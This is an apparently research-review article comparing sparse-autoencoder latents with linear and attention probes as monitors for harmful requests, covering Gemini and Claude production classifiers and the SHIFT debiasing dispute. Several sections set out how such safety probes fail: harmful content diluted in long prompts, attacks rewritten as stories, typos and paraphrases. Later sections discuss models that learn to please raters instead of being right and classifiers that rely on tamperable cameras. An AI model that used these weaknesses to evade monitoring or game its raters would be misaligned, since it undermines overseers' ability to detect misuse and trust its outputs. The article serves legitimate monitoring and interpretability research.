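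One possible cause was the autoencoders' training data. Google DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders for its chat model on web-style text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. The team tried fine-tuning them on real conversations, training new ones from scratch on chat data, resetting some of the latents and adding the probe's prompts to the training data. The choice of method made little difference as long as the autoencoder was trained on chat data. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe. It helped less with the reconstruction, where the OOD loss fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

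### Why the latents fell short

Smith and colleagues offer four candidate explanations:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. This could be a fundamental problem with autoencoders, because harmful intent is just the sort of concept that researchers want from them. Or the concept may be vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the data, but then it is surprising that the linear probe transferred so well.
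- Harmful intent may be a simple combination, but the autoencoder may have learned the underlying concepts in a blurred form, so that a few latents do not capture it.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions altogether. The probe then has to approximate them with the latents it does have.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

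They guess that several of these are true at once. Better training could fix blurred or missing latents, but it would not help if a few latents cannot express harmful intent. If spurious cues are the problem, someone could read the labels and remove the irrelevant latents, but the team had in effect already done this by removing such cues from the data.

The reconstruction experiment suggests that something is missing from the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues have evidence on the other explanations from tasks unrelated to harmful intent. In one, a probe had to tell whether an English sentence contains "living room", and the OOD test used French translations. They took the eight most predictive latents, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant latents. Keeping only the top latent raised the OOD score by 0.024 on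 this task and by 0.052 on another that involved matching questions to answers. On a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

The most relevant latent was unreliable. Described as "mentions of living rooms", it scored 0.99 on its own in English but only 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It therefore detects an English phrase more than the idea of a living room. Its label was accurate for the training data but not elsewhere, and a person choosing latents by their labels would have chosen this one.

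### Finding faults in the training data

The scores in Google DeepMind's comparison understate how useful the latents were, because latents also helped the team prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A detector trained on these prompts could have scored well by treating every question as harmless. The two sources also differed in formatting, such as how often prompts ended in brackets, so the team standardized it before the main test.

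Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe. Smith and colleagues presume that the probe would otherwise have learned the same cues and transferred less well, and they are not sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The winning detector was a linear probe trained on data that an autoencoder had helped to clean. Because the cues are in the text, a company can look for them by running the text through any open model that already has autoencoders and inspecting the latents, even if it wants to monitor a different model.

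Anthropic's researchers had a similar experience with detectors for prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary results from 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe a latent that responded to requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or a list of references. Their latent-based classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless, because it appeared mostly in harmless examples in the machine-written training prompts. When the team added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. A classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake, but the cause was easy to see only with the latents.

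Kantamneni and colleagues questioned whether finding such faults requires an autoencoder. In one of their datasets, which contains texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single autoencoder latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, because the machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a difference unrelated to how people and machines write. The team then ran an ordinary linear probe, trained on the same dataset, over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The tokens it scored highest were also punctuation, so the probe revealed the same fault without an autoencoder.

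The result was similar for CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text often differed from the labels, and on inspection the latent was often right. The linear probe also identified mislabelled sentences. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13%, so some of the supposed errors may be the models' own. The latent's one remaining advantage was that it was much more accurate than the linear probe on the sentences with wrong labels.

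Bricken and colleagues had also compared their latents with a simpler method and found the latents far better at uncovering misleading cues. But for the simpler method, they examined individual numbers in h, each of which usually mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues used a stronger baseline by running the whole probe over a large body of text.

Sparse autoencoders still have two practical advantages here. Neuronpedia provides ready-made labels for their latents, so checking a dataset takes little work. Different cues also appear as separate latents, while a linear probe's single direction tends to show its strongest cue and may hide the next two or three.

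### A test on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a bad choice for autoencoders, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying basketball players. They mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

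A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this common error, the team imitated someone who has to pick a method before seeing the test results. This person trains five kinds of classifier on raw activations, from logistic regression (the linear probe) to small neural networks, and uses whichever does best on validation data. The team then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. If the probes help, the test score of the chosen method should rise.

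Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the baselines slightly lowered the average test score under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Apparently, some of these probes scored best on the validation data but did worse on the test data than the baselines they replaced.

Dense probes have an advantage under ordinary conditions because they have enough data to learn which cues are reliable. The team therefore also tested four difficult conditions, where a bias toward meaningful concepts should matter more.

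| Condition | What the team changed | How it compared the methods | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolkit with and without SAE probes | no meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | toolkit with and without SAE probes | no meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no gain, worse on average |
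| Unfamiliar inputs | 8 datasets with translated, altered or harder test examples | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

The toolkit method needs validation data that resembles the test data, so the team compared two fixed methods directly in the last two conditions. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the method selected SAE probes fairly often, on up to 40 datasets, but they didn't raise the average. Smith and colleagues interpret the same project a little more favourably and mention a possible advantage when there is little data or many labels are wrong, but the published averages don't show one.

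Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for an autoencoder's usefulness, and that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Within those limits, their result agrees with AxBench, where linear probes also beat latents at detection.

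### Which tokens the detector reads

A prompt yields one activation for each token, but a detector has to classify the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the activation at the last token, by which point the model has read everything. Bricken and colleagues instead used max-pooling, which means they trained their classifier on the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in the prompt. Max-pooling suits latents well because most of them are zero most of the time, and a high maximum shows that the latent's concept appeared somewhere.

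With max-pooling, Anthropic's classifiers trained on autoencoder latents matched or slightly beat classifiers trained on raw activations when a language model had written the test prompts. The largest gap was on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or otherwise encoded, where the latents reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The team had also trained its autoencoders on extra biology text, which most users of a public autoencoder cannot do. It asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like a talk at a lab meeting, and considered raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

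The result on translated prompts may be consistent with the "living room" latent's failure in French, because Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents, some of which may respond in several languages.

The latents may also have done well partly because the baseline was weak. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations in the same way, taking the maximum of each number in h across tokens. Suppose a probe has the weights w = (1, −1), a harmful token has h = (2, 0) and a harmless token has h = (0, 5). The tokens score 2 and −5, so the harmful one stands out. Taking the maximum of each number first gives (2, 5), which scores −3, so the harmful token's high score is lost. A probe trained on such maxima can partly adapt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly.

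They built a better baseline, the attention probe, which learns which tokens to read:

score = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The vector v measures how strongly that token indicates the concept, and the vector q determines the token's weight, a_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training fits both vectors to the labelled examples.

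Kantamneni and colleagues then repeated the comparison. When every method read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents across the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes, which also read the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from giving only the SAE probes access to every token.

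Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against explaining every positive result this way. They discuss another study in which SAE classifiers beat baselines that read only the last token, but note that the study also differs from Kantamneni and colleagues' in its model, data, choice of latents and classifier. Pooling also matters less on some tasks. In the Google DeepMind test, taking the maximum over the prompt was only slightly better than reading the token that marks the end of the user's turn, probably because the activations at that token already combine information about the request.

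### Google DeepMind changes course

The Google DeepMind team published its results in March 2025 and announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that the harmful-intent result alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They also cite the failures at steering and on the 113 datasets, an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model using SAE latents, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. The few clear successes they knew of involved rather narrow or artificial tasks.

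Marks argues that sparse probing does not test autoencoders at all, but he also thinks such results should lower expectations for interpretability in general. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and recommended that further research address the defects that hurt them on practical tasks rather than pursue small gains in reconstruction. The team turned to comparing models with one another and to studying reasoning models and models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

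It drew a second, more positive conclusion, that linear probes are good and cheap enough for companies to use them to monitor their models.

### An autoencoder in production

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the best evidence that latents can sometimes make better detectors. Goodfire develops interpretability methods commercially, and Rakuten is a Japanese internet company that wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the detectors could be trained only on invented messages, but they had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

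Goodfire ran the messages through Llama-3.1-8B and trained several kinds of probe on a middle layer. The SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, found more of the personal data in real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did, and they lost less accuracy between synthetic and real text. When asked directly to find personal data, the same Llama model had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed items and false alarms) of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe.

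This contradicts the earlier studies, and Goodfire suggests several reasons. The shift from invented to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those studies. Its autoencoder had only eight times as many latents as there are numbers in the activation, compared with about 32 times as many in most earlier ones, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts into fewer pieces. The probes also had to classify each token rather than a whole prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama handles less well than English. On English-only data, the SAE probes did not beat the ordinary ones.

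But SAE probes did not beat every baseline. Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the same job. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when the detector had to mark exactly the right stretch of text, and did better when marking at least half of it was enough. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes let a company add many more detectors to the same activations at little cost, without retraining a model or disturbing existing detectors.

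### Linear and attention probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both turned to probes on raw activations to monitor for dangerous requests. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations while answering. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the system.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Several of them had worked on the earlier autoencoder tests, but this comparison includes no SAE probe. They trained the detectors on short prompts and tested them on much harder material, including prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations that gradually turn malicious, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

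Long prompts were the main difficulty. If a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score 5, and the other 980 tokens of the prompt each score −1, the average is (20 × 5 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88, so a probe that averages over all tokens classifies the prompt as harmless. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight. If each counts 150 times as much as a harmless token, the 20 tokens make up about 75% of the total weight in this prompt, but only about 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

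Taking the highest token score would avoid this dilution, but then a single odd token among 900,000 could set off an alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table shows how often some of the detectors failed. Its last column is a combined error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

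| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
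| Selected probe (windows of ten tokens) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs, started from an attention probe and, with error rates as its only goal, found another design with a combined error of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tried, but in their table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are slightly ahead, though the margins of error are wide.

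Combining the two methods worked best. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap here too.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained language model. The probe scores the answer as Claude writes it, and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens during training so that one unusual token counts for less. The probe and language model in the second stage pick up partly different signals, so together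 they are more robust than either alone.

In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous version. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier run on everything. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Two of the researchers, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, had worked on Anthropic's latent-based classifiers in 2024, but the newer system uses raw activations.

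### What a near-perfect score leaves open

The results from Gemini make the nearly perfect probe in the earlier Google DeepMind test look less impressive. That test left out long disguises, and its harmless prompts were ordinary requests, which are easier to tell from attacks than legitimate security questions are. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests before the model starts to answer. Their AUROC exceeded 0.9 on both familiar and held-out data, which is good but leaves far more errors than an AUROC of 0.999.

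A detector with an excellent AUROC can still make a poor alarm. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks prompts, but someone still has to choose the score above which the system acts. If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, a threshold that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AUROC of 0.998 was not evidence that a detector was recognising malicious content, and in which acting on a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 made an AI agent less successful.

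Thresholds also transfer less well than rankings. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on the base versions of four model families and applied them to later versions of the same models. Further training had turned the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC stayed about the same. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and lost much of their advantage over a method that looks only at words.

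Smith and colleagues included such prompts in their OOD test and did not see a comparable problem. Their training data already contained harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, and the probe may have learned from it not to rely on alarming words. If so, the choice of training examples can matter as much as the choice between latents and raw activations.

Other papers question whether probes can handle small changes in wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) uses paraphrased instructions to argue that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors break probes for malicious intent that reached an AUROC of 0.998 on clean text from familiar sources. Latents might be more robust to such changes. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia was rewritten in heavily misspelled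 shorthand. The classifier on raw activations changed its prediction, while the latent-based one still classified the question as harmless.

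## Can a spurious correlation be removed without looking inside the model?

The usual way to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue is to train it on examples in which the cue doesn't predict the correct label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) proposed a method called SHIFT for cases where nobody has such examples. SHIFT switches off the sparse autoencoder latents that represent the cue, and it worked almost perfectly in the paper's test. A critic then got the same accuracy by deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" from the text. The spurious correlation in the best-known example can therefore be removed without looking inside the model, and the dispute is now about harder cases.

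### Nurses and professors

Bias in Bios is a public dataset of professional biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The task is to train a classifier on the ambiguous set so that it recognises professions in the balanced set.

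Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for profession, with every female nurse at (1, 1) and every male professor at (−1, −1). A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only profession and a probe with weights (1, 0) uses only gender, yet both classify every training example correctly. They would disagree on a male nurse, at (−1, 1), whom the profession probe scores 1 and the gender probe scores −1. But the training set contains no male nurses, and adding more biographies of female nurses and male professors doesn't help distinguish the probes.

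Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. In half of the balanced biographies, gender and profession go together as they did in training, so the classifier gets both right. In the other half they conflict, so it can get only one right. Its 61.9% accuracy on profession therefore means that it followed gender in about three quarters of the conflicting cases.

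### How SHIFT works

SHIFT stands for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, "feature" being the paper's word for a latent. It has four steps.

1. Find the latents that the classifier uses. Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders at many places in Pythia-70M. For each latent they estimated how much the classifier's error on the ambiguous set would change if the latent were zero, and they kept the 67 with the largest effects.
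2. Have a person judge each latent. The judge looks at passages of general text that activate the latent strongly, and at the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is off. Marks and colleagues considered 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Some of these, for example, promote words associated with women in biographies of women.
3. Switch off the irrelevant latents by setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
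4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those latents off.

The quantity in the first step is

effect = m(x, with the latent set to 0) − m(x)

where x is a biography and m is the classifier's loss, −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. Marks and colleagues instead used gradients, which measure how quickly m changes as a latent changes, at ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

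Retraining in the fourth step can use the same misleading data that caused the problem, because gender is now switched off. In the two-number example, switching it off turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, −1), which leaves only the profession to learn from.

The published version of the paper repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where the judges rejected 43 of 46 latents. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

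| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
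| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matches the classifier trained on balanced data, and its answers agree with the person's gender barely more often than chance. On Gemma, switching off the latents without retraining helps much less, because it also damages the information about professions. Retraining repairs most of that damage without restoring the gender cue.

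Better information would hardly have improved on the human judgments for Pythia. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced set to find the 55 latents that contributed most to recognising gender, and switching those off gave the same 88.5%. They tried the procedure on neurons, the individual numbers inside the model, but could not tell what most of them did. On average, crowdworkers rated the neurons most involved in this task 36 out of 100 for interpretability and the corresponding latents 81.5.

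Besides SHIFT, the concept bottleneck probe is the only method in the table that works without balanced data. Its classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a text's activation and each of a set of concept vectors. On Gemma, the probe did considerably better than SHIFT did without retraining, and it needs no autoencoder.

### Deleting the words instead

An early result suggested that the task might be too easy. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Pythia experiment with latents from only some parts of the model. Switching off gender latents everywhere raised the accuracy from 59% to 88%, and switching off only those at the embedding still raised it to 86%. The embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, so a latent there can respond only to individual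 tokens, not their context.

The critic confirmed this by testing separately the ten embedding latents and the other 45 among the 55 that Marks and colleagues had rejected. Switching off only the ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were switched off.

If latents for single words are enough, deleting the words themselves should also work. The critic deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the ambiguous set. On layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

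Word deletion matches SHIFT only with a favourable choice of layer. On layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, the word-deletion probe reached only 86.5%. A developer with only the ambiguous set could not directly tell that layer 1 was better, since probes on both layers can separate male professors from female nurses. Even on layer 4, though, deletion removes most of the bias with a tiny fraction of the effort.

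The critic also trained a probe directly on the word embeddings, averaged over the whole biography, so it couldn't use word order or context. After deletion it reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. This suggests that telling nurses from professors in these biographies barely requires a language model. The test used a different language model because Pythia's embeddings worked less well. The critic also points out that the debiased probe scored higher for one particular random seed, so the result doesn't establish that deleting words is better than having balanced data.

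One could presumably also skip the training and ask a capable chatbot which profession a biography describes. SHIFT was never very useful for sorting biographies. Marks and colleagues used the dataset as a stand-in for cases in which nobody can supply the right labels, and the critic objects that it is a poor one.

### What Marks concedes

Marks accepts the result. In his reply to the critic, he says a practical task can test two separate things: whether a method works as intended and whether it does better than the alternatives. SHIFT would have failed the first test if switching off the latents had left enough traces of gender for the retrained classifier to relearn the cue, but this did not happen. The critic did refute the claim that SHIFT does better than the alternatives, and Marks thinks people often underrate this kind of evidence.

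Marks doubts that SHIFT can be defended by arguing that it would work on other tasks where word deletion fails. SHIFT may have succeeded on this dataset only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion does. SHIFT still works fairly well without the embedding latents, which he considers very weak evidence against this possibility. Karvonen and colleagues provide slightly stronger evidence, since they reached 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer design at layer 4. Neither result is conclusive, because a latent deep in the model can still represent the word "she".

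Marks mentions as a minor advantage that SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about a cue before deleting the words that carry it. Elsewhere he says he isn't sure interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. The experiment impressed him because SHIFT can remove a known cue without any labelled data that isolates gender.

In that later exchange, under the Google DeepMind team's negative results, he writes that the word-deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on a more complicated task. He does not think it undermines the conceptual argument that interpretability could solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique has a chance. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having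 data that isolates that cognition".

Word deletion also needs no labelled data that isolates gender, only someone who knows English. Bias in Bios therefore doesn't support the claim that interpretability is almost the only approach that can solve this problem. That claim needs evidence from cases where there is no convenient list of words for the cue.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks makes the argument in a 2024 essay, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, which calls SHIFT the strongest proof of concept so far for using interpretability to reduce existential risk from AI. The essay starts from two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, and a set of ambiguous inputs on which they always agree:

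C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every ambiguous input x

Only one of the two models reaches its answers in the intended way. The task is to find out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs. We can examine the activations inside both, but cannot see any labelled example on which they disagree. In the hard version, we see no inputs from outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, we see such inputs, but without labels. For Bias in Bios, this would mean reading a male nurse's biography without being told that he is a nurse.

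The probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are such a pair. They give the same outputs on the available biographies, so any method that uses only those outputs must treat them alike. A method that can identify what each weight refers to can tell them apart.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why labelled data might be missing in practice. First, examples of different classes may come from different sources, so any difference between the sources is a potential cue. If all the X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. Second, people train some AI systems by rating their answers. If the raters can check only easy answers, being right and looking right to the rater predict the reward equally well. A model that has learned to please the rater will then behave like one that has learned to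 be right, except on questions too hard to check.

A commenter doubts that the problem will arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability. This is surely correct for nurses and professors, because swapping "he" and "she" in the training biographies would produce correctly labelled male nurses and female professors in an afternoon. It is less clear for answers that nobody can check. Researchers could use raters who lack a crucial fact that the researchers know, which would give them labelled cases where the right answer differs from the convincing one. Those cases would separate the truth from what the raters believe, but perhaps not from what the best-informed people believe.

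Another commenter questions whether SHIFT really works without data that separates gender from profession, since the judges interpreted latents by looking at general text, which surely mentions some male nurses. Marks replies that the ambiguous biographies alone would have served about as well, because a latent that activates only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in them. The judges could not strictly rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers this hypothesis rather crazy. He admits that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

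The reply addresses how the latents are interpreted but not how they were learned. Training an autoencoder only on text about male professors and female nurses would do little to encourage separate latents for gender and profession, since a single latent for both would keep fewer latents active. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders could separate the two because they learned from general text, in which gender and profession vary independently. So the claim is that interpretability doesn't need *labelled* data that separates the cue from the intended signal. Marks's rules allow this because they permit the use of any available unlabelled text.

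The essay also describes a case where Marks expects SHIFT's judging step to fail completely. Suppose one classifier picks out true statements, while another picks out statements that intelligent people would consider true. The second classifier might have a latent that represents "true according to smart humans". On every passage that a person can check, that latent would look just like a latent for "true", so judging the latents would be as hard as judging the classifier itself. An exception would be if the classifier used a giveaway latent, such as one for the intelligence of the person asking, to decide what to answer and not merely how to phrase it.

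Marks is more hopeful about measurement tampering. Suppose an AI system guards a vault and reports whether the contents are safe. A good classifier's answer depends on the contents and a bad one's only on what the cameras show, so the two agree as long as nobody interferes with the cameras. But the bad classifier still relies on them, and a latent about cameras should be easy to recognise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a benchmark for the relaxed version of this problem, and Marks worries that interpretability will struggle to be useful elsewhere if it cannot do well there.

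SHIFT therefore has an advantage only where a person would recognise the cue on seeing its latent but could not remove it from the text or produce examples without it. If the cue shows in single words, deleting them is easier, and if it is nearly indistinguishable from the intended concept, nobody can tell which latents belong to which.

### Cues that are harder to delete

A decisive test would use a cue of this intermediate kind and compare SHIFT with the best alternative that has the same information. Several later experiments meet some of these conditions.

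Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of autoencoder quality. They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored each autoencoder by

score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the latents are turned off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For the original Pythia experiment, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, so SHIFT without retraining closed 86% of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle.

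They added a second dataset, Amazon reviews, in which the two concepts are the product category and whether the review is positive. Marks suggests that this dataset might be suitable for comparing SHIFT with word deletion. Sentiment is harder to delete than gender because English has few gendered pronouns and titles but many words that express approval, and the effect of those words depends on context, as in "not good". A crude list of them would probably still remove much of the signal, so the task is only moderately harder. Autoencoders improved the biased classifiers on this dataset too.

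In the biographies experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers relied mainly on profession on Gemma-2-2B, unlike on Pythia. They therefore reversed the task, treating profession as the unwanted cue and gender as the target. Switching off latents raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. Many different words in a biography indicate profession, such as those for employers, degrees, tools and publications, so deleting a short list of words would not remove the cue. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that switching off latents can do more than delete a few words.

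However, these figures are the best that any tested autoencoder achieved, and picking the best one requires balanced data. Karvonen and colleagues also did not try to beat other ways of removing a concept, because they wanted to rank autoencoders. We therefore don't know how well a longer list of deleted words, or a language model told to rewrite the biographies without any hint of the profession, would have done on the same task.

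Their measure also has a faster version, which chooses latents using a probe trained to recognise the unwanted cue. Training the probe requires labelled examples of that cue, and Marks's argument depends on not having them. With those labels, one could compute a difference-in-means direction for gender and remove it from the activations without an autoencoder. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, includes both versions, again on biographies and Amazon reviews. The score measures whether an autoencoder keeps two concepts in separate latents. SHIFT requires this separation, but a high score does not mean that a person without labels could have found the right latents, or that a simpler method would have failed.

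Leaving out the judge also makes a good score easier to get by accident. Karvonen and colleagues devised a related measure that switches off the latents for one class, such as one product category, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. Without a judge, an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on it. The researchers suspect this happened because thousands of its latents are active at once, more than there are numbers in the activation, which gives the procedure enough latents to remove almost anything. But Claude, the judge, agreed only moderately with human raters, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and it tended to overlook relevant latents.

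Other researchers have kept using the original biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the same analysis to a Bias in Bios classifier on Pythia-70M, with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the dataset to test whether several autoencoders together remove the gender cue better than one. These comparisons can show which autoencoder is better, but an improvement on this dataset is little evidence that anybody needs an autoencoder.

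In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to stop Gemma-2-9B from linking professions with race and gender while preserving its ability to recognise which groups a name suggests. Deleting words cannot fix this bias, because it lies in the model's learned associations and the name or profession is what the model is supposed to process. Switching off selected autoencoder latents reduced the stereotypes and left name recognition intact. Latents chosen for their effect on the output worked better for stereotypes about professions, while those chosen for their correlation with the concept worked better for bias about education. This supports the idea that autoencoders can separate a stereotype from the knowledge it is based on. But the problem differs from Marks's because researchers can easily write test cases that isolate such stereotypes, and a developer could fine-tune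 on similar cases.

Researchers could also switch off unwanted concepts while fine-tuning a whole language model, so that the training cannot build on them. SHIFT's last step already does this for a linear classifier. The critic of the biographies experiment counts work by Casademunt et al. (2025) among several promising follow-ups on more complex data, but considers them all fairly artificial. At the time, the critic knew of no attempt to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as correctness and flattery.

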